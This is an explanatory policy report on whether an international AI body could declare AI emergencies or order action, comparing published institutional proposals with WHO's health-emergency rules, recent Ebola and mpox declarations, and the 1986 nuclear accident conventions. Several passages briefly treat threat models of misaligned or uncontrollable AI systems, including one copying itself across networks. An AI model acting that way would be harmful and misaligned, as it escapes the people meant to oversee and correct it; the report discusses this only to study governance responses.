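# Emergency powers and rapid-response authority for an international AI body

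## Emergency response in published lists of functions for AI institutions

People who propose an international AI body usually begin by listing the jobs it might do, such as setting safety standards, inspecting data centres or spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. A list that sorts possible institutions by their jobs is called a functional typology. Researchers and a UN expert group published several in 2023 and 2024, while politicians and company heads were calling for a global AI agency, and a few more have appeared since.

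One of the earliest has no entry for emergency response, and it would be easy to conclude from it that the whole field left the job out. For most of the lists that is wrong. Of seven published between July 2023 and November 2025, five name emergency response in some form. None of the seven, though, settles who could make a declaration, meaning a formal finding that an AI emergency exists. Nor does any of them give a body a defined power to follow up with a binding order, a decision that states or companies must by law carry out. (An AI emergency is an event involving AI that threatens severe harm across borders and needs a faster or larger response than one state can give.)

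### The researchers' lists

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that AI governance might need at the international level, none of which is emergency response. Four concern research and access: supporting AI safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves. The paper, by eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, groups these functions into four model institutions, and its summary gives none of them an emergency role.

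This is a little surprising, given that the dangers they had in mind included AI systems that can reinvent dangerous chemicals, cyberweapons that threaten critical infrastructure, and accidents with serious global consequences. Nearly all the remedies they proposed for these dangers act before anyone trains or releases a harmful system. A footnote on protocols for developers does raise the possibility of monitoring a system after release to identify and respond to unforeseen risks.

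Ho and colleagues called their taxonomy non-exhaustive, so the absence of an emergency role does not show that they considered and rejected one. One of their functions could serve in an emergency, since a body that managed computing power might be able to withhold it from a dangerous system. However, they raised the control of inputs as a longer-term measure, for a time when many actors can obtain systems capable of significant harm.

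*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects forty-nine published proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models, the fifth of which is "stabilization and emergency response". This broad category includes routine searches for weak points that could lead to accidents, as well as measures to keep states from stumbling into a military conflict over AI. The functions that deal with emergencies themselves are early warning, a coordinated response, and what Maas and Villalobos call common knowledge of an emergency, which means that every government knows about the event and knows that the others know.

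Few proposals fall under emergency response. Maas and Villalobos describe two, neither of which is mainly an emergency service. The Global Foresight Observatory is meant to improve political and technical preparedness for new technologies. The Geotechnology Stability Board would coordinate national regulators and might block uploads of highly dangerous models.

Maas and Villalobos list several precedents for emergency response. AI researchers had already cited three of them: the Financial Stability Board (FSB), in which finance officials from the major economies watch for risks to the world's financial system; the UN's disaster-risk office; and the "red notice" alerts of the police organisation Interpol. Maas and Villalobos added two that, by their reading, nobody had yet brought into the AI debate. One was the "public health emergency of international concern", an alert that the head of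 the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare. The other was the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) procedure under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Researchers had often cited the IAEA as a model for inspections but seem to have overlooked its role in accidents.

A count of two proposals understates the interest in emergencies, because the review files some relevant proposals under other headings. Maas and Villalobos put two of these under the enforcement of restrictions rather than the fifth heading. One is the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's proposed agency, whose functions would include giving early notice of emergencies, and the other is a watchdog that could halt unlawful projects.

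By March 2024, the idea of a single agency performing every function was losing support. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the expectation that AI will instead be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. It condenses earlier proposals into four functions: scientific understanding, common standards, shared access and collective security. The section on collective security includes a subsection on crisis preparedness and response.

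The precedents cited for emergency response come mostly from finance and health. They include the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in April 2009 during the financial crisis, and a WHO outbreak network of more than 250 technical institutions and networks. For the remote possibility of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, the Carnegie Endowment looked to planetary defence, the international effort to track asteroids that might hit the Earth. The comparison is imperfect in some ways, since AI involves commercial interests and asteroids do not, but it is relevant because governments already pay to watch for a disaster that they think very unlikely.

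After discussing the difficulties of an IAEA-style inspectorate and of multilateral export controls, the Carnegie Endowment thought a crisis mechanism might be a more feasible form of security cooperation in the short term. It wanted this mechanism to go beyond collecting incident reports and act against threats, but it did not specify who would decide on that action or whether anyone would have to comply. Those questions are harder to answer in a regime complex, where by definition no member institution has authority over the rest. The Carnegie Endowment counted the lack of even a "high-level conductor" among the weaknesses of the arrangement.

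### The UN advisory body's two reports

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of thirty-nine experts, addressed emergency response twice and was more cautious the second time. The UN (2023) launched the group's interim report on 21 December 2023 and presented seven functions for international governance as the report's central proposal. The sixth function combined coordinating emergency response with monitoring risks and reporting incidents, which gave emergency response a prominent place alongside standards and scientific assessment.

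The interim report also contains a timetable, in which shared "off-switches" for AI systems appear only after the 36-month mark. Counted from publication, that is late December 2026 at the earliest. Of all the items in the seven lists, an off-switch is the closest to an instrument of command.

The UN (2024) released its advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The report recommended an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and capacity, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these is an emergency mechanism. The office comes closest, because the advisory body wanted it in place to respond to unforeseen developments in AI. However, its suggested first-year work consists of tasks such as servicing the panel and the dialogue, planning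 the fund, and reporting to member states. One of these tasks is indirectly relevant to emergencies, since the office was to make the comparison of risk thresholds across countries an early topic for the dialogue.

The closing chapter of the UN report, on a possible international AI agency, still includes emergency response. The group's terms of reference had invited it to make detailed recommendations for such an agency, but it decided not to recommend one for the time being. It did list six things an agency could do, including setting safety norms, monitoring systems that might threaten international peace, investigating incidents and verifying compliance. The fifth is coordinating "accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm" in AI safety incidents.

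"Coordinate" is a weaker verb than "declare" or "order". The phrase also places emergency response between holding someone responsible and compensating the victims, which suggests work after the damage at least as much as work to stop it. The same chapter mentions enforcement powers as something member states might have to consider if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, but it does not connect these powers with emergencies. In the lessons the experts drew from the FSB and the IAEA about severe risks, the international body monitors and coordinates, while the member states intervene.

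The chapter also contains a good argument against its own patience. AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, the advisory body wrote, so a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. Yet it tied any move towards an agency to thresholds of just that kind:

- the prospect that someone is developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
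- indications that AI systems have qualities that suggest the emergence of "superintelligence".

Until then, the experts advised monitoring. Specialists would watch for new developments, and over time governments could use the policy dialogue to share information about incidents that stretch or exceed the capacities of existing agencies. The experts expected continued scientific assessment to keep the world from being caught by surprise.

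The two positions are hard to reconcile. An uncontrollable system in development is already close to an emergency, but member states would only begin to consider a formal process once that threshold was reached. Drafting, ratification and recruitment would still have to follow. Scientific assessment helps with a danger that grows over years, as experts come to agree on it. The final report's only provision for a danger that develops within weeks is a forum for discussing incidents.

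### Two lists from 2025

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is a proposal rather than a survey, but its list of tasks clearly follows the older pattern. (The NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) The proposed International AI Agency would develop safeguard standards, conduct monitoring and inspections, and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. The proposal attributes the same three tasks to the IAEA, and neither description mentions nuclear accidents.

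The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses much stronger language. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the project's two leaders came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. The paper suggests a UN platform on AI, with a mandate from the General Assembly, that would coordinate, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions could gradually add legal duties for states. The platform would strengthen cross-border emergency response mechanisms, and one of its models is the emergency framework of the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO issues its alerts. The measures proposed in an appendix go as far as suspending experiments and halting deployment.

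This goes further than any of the earlier lists, but it is still far from a usable power. The chapter on the platform does not specify what would count as an emergency, who would decide that one exists, or whether a state could refuse to act. The contributors also want the whole system to rest on sovereign equality, which is hard to reconcile with an international body ordering a halt to a deployment inside a member state. The document is not independent confirmation of what the UN experts had proposed, because five members of the UN advisory body, including the project's co-leader Zeng Yi, are among its contributors.

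| List | Does it name emergency response? | Power to declare an emergency | Power to order action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | No | None | None for emergencies |
| Maas and Villalobos, 2023 | Yes, in one of seven models | Only by example (WHO's alert) | None under that model, apart from possible blocking of model uploads |
| UN advisory body, interim report, 2023 | Yes, in the sixth of seven functions | None | Undefined; shared "off-switches" after more than 36 months |
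| Carnegie Endowment, 2024 | Yes, under collective security | None | None |
| UN advisory body, final report, 2024 | Yes, as a possible task of an agency it did not recommend | None | None for emergencies; general enforcement powers as a later option |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025 | No | None | None for emergencies |
| World Internet Conference, 2025 | Yes, as a task of a UN platform | Undefined | Undefined; measures include halting deployment |

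### Why the lists stop short of authority

The authors give some of the reasons themselves. Others are inferences from the way they worked.

The best-documented reason is that governments did not want a powerful agency. The UN advisory body, which held dozens of consultations in 2024, reported that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It therefore limited itself to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. The Carnegie Endowment also pointed to the rivalry between the United States and China, and to the profits and strategic advantages that states and companies hope to gain. It is a fairly safe inference that governments were protecting their sovereignty as well as their budgets.

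Such reluctance is a good explanation for the lack of emergency authority, but a poor one for leaving emergency response off a list altogether. Ho and colleagues included compliance monitoring and the control of chips, both of which intrude on a state at least as much as an emergency alert does. The Carnegie Endowment also judges weaker forms of crisis preparation to be one of the easier things for rival powers to agree on.

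The choice of precedents probably explains more of the lack of emergency functions in the list by Ho and colleagues. They wrote that their four model institutions draw on earlier proposals and existing organisations, among them the UN's climate science panel, the civil aviation agency, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the particle physics laboratory CERN. Those bodies spend most of their time on reports, standards, purchasing and research, so a list modelled on them will contain the same functions. It is an inference that these precedents crowded out emergency response.

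The IAEA is a useful check on that inference because its functions include accident notification and assistance, which AI researchers could have borrowed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear comparisons, lists the functions they usually derive from the agency: promoting safe use, establishing standards, technical research, safeguards and cooperation. That list omits both emergency functions too. AI researchers mostly borrowed the functions that concern routine operation and the spread of weapons.

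The selection may reflect a wider tendency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance concentrates on preventing failures and neglects the capacity to respond together when prevention fails. The main evidence is AI companies' safety policies, which contain tests for dangerous capabilities, conditions for release and limits on use, but little about what several organisations should do at once in a crisis. Mengesha's map of the broader field shows the same imbalance, with coordination as its least explored part.

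Mengesha's explanation is economic. Everybody benefits from a robust response system, but the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, narrow a product's release or pay for standby capacity. A company that publishes its exact crisis plans also loses room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In laboratory games about climate change, players pay into a common pot to avoid a catastrophe that strikes once a threshold is crossed. Contributions collapse when players do not know where the threshold is, even among people who would prefer to cooperate.

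Mengesha makes these points about companies and about AI governance in general. Applying them to typologies of international institutions is an inference, but Ho and colleagues fit the pattern closely, since they begin with dangerous chemicals and cyberweapons and end with standards and safety research. The emphasis on prevention is also defensible. Mengesha agrees that prevention remains the better investment against existential risk, and claims only that accepting some failures as inevitable changes where additional effort does the most good.

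Some may also doubt that any international body could act in time. The emergency model had attracted too few proposals to have many critics, so Maas and Villalobos tentatively sketched this objection themselves. They suggested that once a dangerous AI system is already in use, countries might find it very difficult to coordinate, communicate and carry out countermeasures, or might act far too slowly to stop a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It is unclear whether this worry kept emergency response off anyone's list, and there is little evidence that it did.

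The argument about speed is a more serious objection to the idea itself than any of the other explanations, but its strength depends on the task. A warning only has to reach the governments and companies that can act on it. A joint countermeasure takes longer, because they have to agree on what is happening and then carry out compatible plans. The time available also depends on the event. A system that is already copying itself from one network to another leaves far less time than a flaw in a popular model that criminals exploit over several weeks. The UN experts also thought that events may outrun any response that governments improvise, but they saw this as a reason to prepare early. The two arguments are compatible, since slow institutions may be useless in the fastest cases and still be worth building for the rest, provided that they exist before the event.

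*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis, and that even crisis may not be enough, since action on climate change, a slow crisis, remains difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. The Carnegie Endowment's examples fit the first claim. The FSB came out of the 2008–09 financial crisis, and WHO opened its centre for pandemic intelligence in September 2021, well into the COVID-19 pandemic. On this view, the lists lack emergency authority because no AI disaster has yet persuaded governments to grant it. This is an inference, but it would explain why the advisory body saw the danger of waiting and still recommended only monitoring.

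Institutions take a long time to mature once they exist. Maas and Villalobos cite the IAEA, founded in 1957, which adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Earlier regimes also learned to coordinate through decades of practice, often from their failures. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can safely rely on learning this way, since the potential harm is growing while the time to respond shrinks, and concludes that the capacity to coordinate must be in place before the kind of shock that has usually produced it.

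## The World Health Organization's power to declare a health emergency

The lists of functions for an AI body do not specify who could declare an emergency. In public health, WHO's member states settled that question in 2005, when they revised the International Health Regulations. The Regulations, which now have 197 states as parties, give WHO's head, the Director-General, the power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

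The Director-General alone decides whether to declare a health emergency. Governments do not vote on it, and the state where the outbreak began cannot veto it. After declaring one, however, the Director-General can only issue recommendations, which states are not legally bound to follow. The International Health Regulations are much stricter about sharing information, and require a government to tell WHO about a dangerous outbreak within a day of assessing it.

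### From an outbreak to a declaration

Suppose that a provincial hospital reports a cluster of deaths from an unexplained fever. Under Article 5 of the Regulations, the government should already have the capacity to notice such a cluster and work out what it is. Annex 1 allows national officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and Annex 2 gives them a chart with four questions:

- Does the event seriously affect people's health?
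- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Could it well spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

If a government answers yes to at least two of the questions, it has a legal duty to notify WHO of the event within a set time. Governments must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza, regardless of the answers. The fourth question makes other countries' likely reaction a reason to notify, although fear of that reaction is probably the best reason a government has for keeping quiet.

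Under Article 6, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, through an office that can be reached at any time. The government must then keep sending case counts, laboratory results and details of the measures it has taken. Because the 24 hours run from the assessment, the deadline does not apply while a government is still working out what it is dealing with.

Under Article 9, WHO can take up unofficial reports, for example from doctors or journalists, without waiting for the affected government to notify it. Other states must tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if they find imported cases. Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. Article 10 gives that government 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. If the government then declines WHO's offer of help, WHO should share what it knows with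 other states when the risk is large enough.

Under Article 11 of the International Health Regulations, WHO generally does not share a state's notification with other states until the Director-General declares an emergency, WHO confirms that the disease has spread internationally, or there is evidence that control measures will probably fail. A government can therefore ask for advice without immediately losing tourism, but its neighbours may learn of the danger late.

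Article 12 governs the declaration, which the Regulations call a "determination". An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, endangers other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially requires a coordinated international response. Many outbreaks fit this definition, so it leaves a lot to judgement. It also covers illness of any origin, so the Regulations would already apply to an outbreak of a pathogen designed with the help of AI.

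The Director-General first consults the affected state. If they agree there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which recommendations to issue. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. The Director-General picks the committee's members, mostly from a standing roster, and they should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting. Under Article 49 the Director-General makes the final decision either way, so a government that objects gains little more than a two-day delay and a hearing.

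### What a declaration sets off

After a declaration, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations under Article 15. Article 18 lists options ranging from no special measures to quarantine, refusing entry to travellers and destroying contaminated cargo. The Director-General must consider whether milder measures would work as well, under Article 17. Even the most drastic recommendations are "non-binding advice" as defined in Article 1.

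The recommendations have an expiry clause, under which they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, by up to three months at a time. They may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, after the declaration. WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014, so on a literal reading its recommendations should have ended in May 2015, but the polio emergency is still open and WHO has kept reissuing the advice. Exceeding the limit has done little visible harm, presumably because nobody has to obey the advice, but it would be harder to tolerate if the power were one to shut down computers.

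A state that wants stricter measures than WHO advises can take them under Article 43. The measures must be based on scientific evidence or, where that is insufficient, on the available information, and they must not be more restrictive than reasonable alternatives. If a state turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO may ask the state to reconsider but cannot impose a penalty.

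A declaration therefore works mainly through other people's decisions. Donors release money, health ministries activate their plans, and some organisations have procedures that start when the Director-General declares an emergency. For instance, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat announced in *Day Zero* (2026) that the Ebola declaration of May 2026 had started its 100-day clock for developing vaccines and treatments. An AI body with no power to give orders could work similarly if governments and companies agreed beforehand what they would do when it declared an emergency.

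### Nine declarations since 2009

WHO issued emergency advice before its rules explicitly gave it the power to do so. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the International Health Regulations still covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO nevertheless issued a global alert on 12 March, and on 2 April it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong. In 2005 the member states wrote this power into the Regulations, and Directors-General have since declared nine emergencies.

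| Outbreak | Declared | Ended | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 | In favour |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still open | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | In favour |
| Zika and associated birth defects | February 2016 | November 2016 | In favour |
| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | July 2019 | June 2020 | In favour, after advising against it three times |
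| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | In favour, after an earlier split |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 | Majority against |
| Mpox | August 2024 | September 2025 | In favour |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | May 2026 | WHO updated its recommendations in November 2026 | Met two days later and agreed |

Critics have attacked the timing from both sides. The H1N1 declaration came more than a month after the virus emerged, when WHO knew of cases in only three countries, and some argued that it was feeding public fear. In 2014 the complaint was the opposite. WHO's office in Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March, but the Director-General at the time, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency until 8 August. By then the virus had been spreading intensely for months in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and cases had just appeared in Nigeria and the United States. More than 11,000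 people died in West Africa. The sequence left a lasting suspicion that WHO moves when rich countries feel threatened. (The UN Security Council passed its own resolution on Ebola that September, and another on COVID-19 in 2020.)

The committees have also been inconsistent in their reasons. Thirteen times before October 2018, a committee declined to recommend a declaration, saying the event did not meet the conditions. In April 2019, the committee on Ebola in the eastern DRC instead said it saw no "added benefit" in declaring an emergency, though added benefit is not among the criteria in the Regulations. By its next meeting, in June, the virus had crossed into Uganda and the outbreak had killed more than 1,400 people. The committee again advised against a declaration. It judged the overall risk of international spread low and the risk of damage to the Congolese economy high.

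The emergency committee changed its mind after an Ebola case appeared in Goma, a Congolese city with an international airport. The WHO declared an emergency on 17 July 2019, three days after a laboratory confirmed the case. Because the committees meet in private and publish only part of their reasoning, outsiders cannot tell how often economic concerns have influenced other decisions.

The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and remained divided. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until 30 January, after the committee had met again and agreed. Between 22 and 30 January, WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from a few hundred to nearly 8,000. Article 12 did not require him to wait for his advisers to agree. It is hard to say what an earlier declaration would have achieved, because many governments did little in the weeks after the one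 he made.

In July 2022, nine members of the committee opposed declaring mpox an emergency and six supported it. Director-General Tedros declared one on 23 July anyway. Until then, every Director-General had followed the committee's advice. The decision made clear that the Director-General holds the power to declare an emergency, but it also raised the question of what the committee is for if the Director-General can disregard a majority of it.

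### Ebola in 2026

In the most recent case, Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May 2026 before convening the committee. He was the first Director-General to do so, as Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*. According to WHO AFRO (2026), the organisation's African office, a laboratory in Kinshasa had confirmed Bundibugyo virus disease, a rare form of Ebola, on 15 May in cases from Ituri, an eastern province of the DRC. Uganda had also confirmed two imported cases, on 15 and 16 May.

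WHO's statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gives the reasons for the declaration. Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first thirteen samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than had been detected. The virus also had no approved vaccine or treatment.

Tedros relied on the second paragraph of Article 12, which applies when the affected states agree. That paragraph can be read as requiring the committee's views only on recommendations. But the fourth paragraph includes the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" before any determination, and the committee had not yet advised him. WHO maintained that it had followed the rules, according to NAN's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. The committee met on 19 May and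 agreed with Tedros, so the legal question has had no practical effect so far.

From laboratory confirmation to declaration, the process took two days. The virus had been spreading for much longer. WHO staff told reporters that the outbreak had probably started a couple of months earlier. Anderson gives several reasons why nobody caught it:

- Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the region.
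- The usual tests look for the Zaire species of the virus and missed this one.
- Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, out of a province at war.

The American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, complained that WHO had been "a little late". Tedros replied that WHO supports the work of countries and does not replace it. Rubio's complaint about the timing is fair, but he overlooked how much WHO depends on national authorities to find an outbreak. A faster declaration procedure would have saved hours or perhaps a day, whereas a test for the right virus might have saved weeks.

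The early declaration did not bring the epidemic under control. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reports 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths by mid-August, making it the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. Tedros told the committee on 18 August that the epidemic "had a big head start". Two vaccines had entered human trials by then, but none had been approved, and the 100-day deadline was a week away. The Independent Panel, which reviews pandemic preparedness, called for a major acceleration of public health measures, financing and coordination in *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), but the Congolese health minister described the response as very rapid and vigorous.

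By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. This suggests that the speed of a declaration is a poor measure of an emergency system. The declaration may still have helped, since nobody can know how the outbreak would have gone without it.

### Whether states follow the advice

In May 2026, WHO advised the rest of the world that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade. WHO argued that such measures "have no basis in science" and push people towards unmonitored crossings. DW described numerous footpaths in the border area, besides the official posts. The full recommendations followed on 22 May in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). They were more mildly worded, stating that WHO did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry to travellers from the affected countries.

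Several governments did these things regardless. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists them:

- Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry from the DRC and Uganda on 19 May, the day the committee met.
- Canada announced a 90-day ban on residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan on 26 May.
- The United States banned non-citizens who had travelled to the same three countries. In July it also stopped American citizens in the DRC from flying home commercially until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country.

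The American, Canadian and Bahraini bans cover South Sudan, although WHO's May statements reported no cases there. At the end of May, News On AIR's *WHO chief calls for reconsideration of travel bans* (2026) reported that Tedros, speaking from Ituri, had asked governments to reconsider their bans. In June, the United States urged European countries to impose bans too. The European Commission declined, saying there was no evidence for additional border measures. The Dutch airline KLM still cancelled its flights to Uganda, because other countries' entry rules also applied to its crews.

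Dozens of states also restricted travel from West Africa in 2014, and many closed their borders to travellers from China in early 2020, in both cases against WHO's advice. Such measures can be legal, since a state with a scientific case can rely on Article 43, but they punish countries that report an outbreak honestly. Reuters described the 2026 declaration as the event that prompted governments to tighten their travel rules, so the declaration may have helped cause some of the restrictions that WHO was advising against.

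States seem readier to follow advice when it suits their own interests. WHO had asked the affected countries to consider postponing mass gatherings. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people, though it might well have done so without the advice.

### The 2024 amendments

Governments decided to revise the Regulations because of COVID-19. The United States began the process in January 2022 by proposing a broad package of amendments, and other members then submitted more than 300 proposals. Negotiators agreed on a much smaller set, which the World Health Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025.

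The best-known change is a new level of alert above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General declares it by the same procedure. It applies only to a communicable disease that already qualifies as a PHEIC and that meets four further conditions, all of them together:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
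- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before the harm occurs. The new level gives a clearer signal about scale but adds hardly any power, since the recommendations that follow are still non-binding and have the same expiry clause.

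Other amendments oblige WHO to help states obtain vaccines, tests and treatments during any PHEIC. The states' own obligations are subject to national law and available resources. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concluded that WHO has only limited authority to act on access to health products. The amendments also create a committee of member states to support implementation, but it cannot enforce anything, although the United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger mechanism.

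The new alert may matter more through another treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025. The agreement has no emergency procedure of its own and relies on the Director-General's declarations, so declaring a pandemic emergency would activate some of its duties. As part of the plan, manufacturers would set aside a share of their vaccines and medicines for WHO to distribute. Governments must first finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and WHO (2026) reported in July that they were still negotiating it.

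An AI body might learn from how these amendments became law. A change to WHO regulations binds every party that does not object by a deadline, which is much faster than waiting for nearly two hundred parliaments to ratify it. In 2022 the members cut the time for objecting to future amendments from eighteen months to ten.

This seems to have partly backfired. By early 2026 eleven states had rejected the 2024 amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because they needed parliamentary approval first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have done so for political reasons, mostly a fear of interference with national sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter timetable itself, so the amendments were due to take effect for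 them only in September 2026.

The older text still applies to the states that rejected the amendments. They have not accepted the pandemic emergency as a level of alert, so if the Director-General declared one, its legal effect for them would be uncertain. The PHEIC would presumably still apply to them, since every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC.

The United States, which first proposed rewriting the Regulations and then rejected the result, has gone further than any other government on that list. It left WHO in January 2026 and, as Anderson notes, has also withdrawn its funding. Any emergency body for AI would face a comparable risk of US withdrawal, and perhaps a worse one, because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

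### Tiers and regional alerts

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) has no intermediate level, which critics have long found too crude. A committee facing a worrying but contained outbreak must choose between a full international alarm and none. This helps explain why the committee repeatedly hesitated over Ebola in 2018 and 2019, when it feared that an alarm would damage the economy of a country that was already struggling.

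WHO now has some ways to make its message more exact. When Tedros declared a PHEIC in May 2026, he also stated that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and he repeated both findings in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The May recommendations also gave countries different advice depending on their risk, which WHO rated as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for everyone else. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the declaration is crude, but it had a limited effect on behaviour. Canada and the United States restricted entry even though they were in the low-risk group.

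The new level added by the 2024 amendments also doesn't address the committee's hesitation, because it is stronger than a PHEIC. In 2018 and 2019 the committee might have used a weaker warning. Some governments had proposed an "early action alert" for events that need WHO's advice but fall short of a PHEIC, but the member states rejected it. Several countries also wanted a regional version of the PHEIC. The expert committee that reviewed the amendments noted that WHO had already declared PHEICs for outbreaks largely within one region, and warned that another mechanism might duplicate or fragment the system.

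Regional organizations outside WHO have created their own alerts anyway. In 2022 the European Union gave itself the power to declare health emergencies, and the African Union strengthened its health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), which could now declare a "public health emergency of continental security". African governments had pressed ahead with the agency after the slow response to Ebola in 2014, and the unequal distribution of vaccines during COVID-19 added to the case for declaring emergencies themselves.

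Africa CDC first used its own power to declare an emergency on 13 August 2024, over mpox, and Tedros declared a PHEIC the next day. Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* (2026) treats this sequence as a significant moment in which a regional institution asserted its own authority. Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene his committee, so the evidence that Africa CDC pressured WHO into its declaration is thin, though it may have done so.

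In 2026 the order was reversed, and WHO declared an emergency first. Xinhua's *Africa CDC Declares Ebola Outbreak Public Health Emergency Of Continental Security* dates Africa CDC's declaration to 18 May, a day after WHO's. Africa CDC acted on the advice of its own expert group and cited a clause of its statute on coordinating responses to emergencies.

A threatened region can declare its own emergency when the global body hesitates, and the people making that decision may know local conditions better. In Africa, however, the legal basis is weak because the agency's statute does not define a continental emergency or set criteria for one. In 2024 the expert group drew up its own criteria under nine headings, ranging from the severity of the disease to public fear, and a later group could change them during an outbreak. Regional and global declarations that use different definitions can also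 confuse governments when they need a clear message.

After the mpox declarations, WHO's African office and Africa CDC agreed on a joint plan with one team and one budget, which helped with surveillance, testing and vaccination. Shortfalls remained and grew worse when American funding lapsed. Neither organisation has the money or staff to deliver vaccines, medicines and health workers on its own.

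## The nuclear accident conventions on early notification and assistance

WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency but cannot order anyone to act. The head of the IAEA can do neither when a nuclear reactor fails. The agency works under two conventions from 1986. One requires a state to warn others when an accident may send radioactive material across its border, and the other sets the terms on which states ask each other for help. They are a good test of how much an emergency regime can achieve without the power to declare emergencies or give orders.

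### From Chernobyl to two treaties in five months

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told neither its neighbours nor the IAEA. The rest of the world began to find out on the morning of 28 April, when radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff worked out that the contamination was coming from outside the plant. The Soviet government confirmed the accident that evening in a few sentences on the television news. By then, governments downwind had lost two days in which they could have prepared advice on milk, vegetables and iodine tablets.

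The IAEA's members adopted both conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed only three states to join before it could take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway joined on the first day, so it took effect on 27 October. The Assistance Convention took effect in February 1987.

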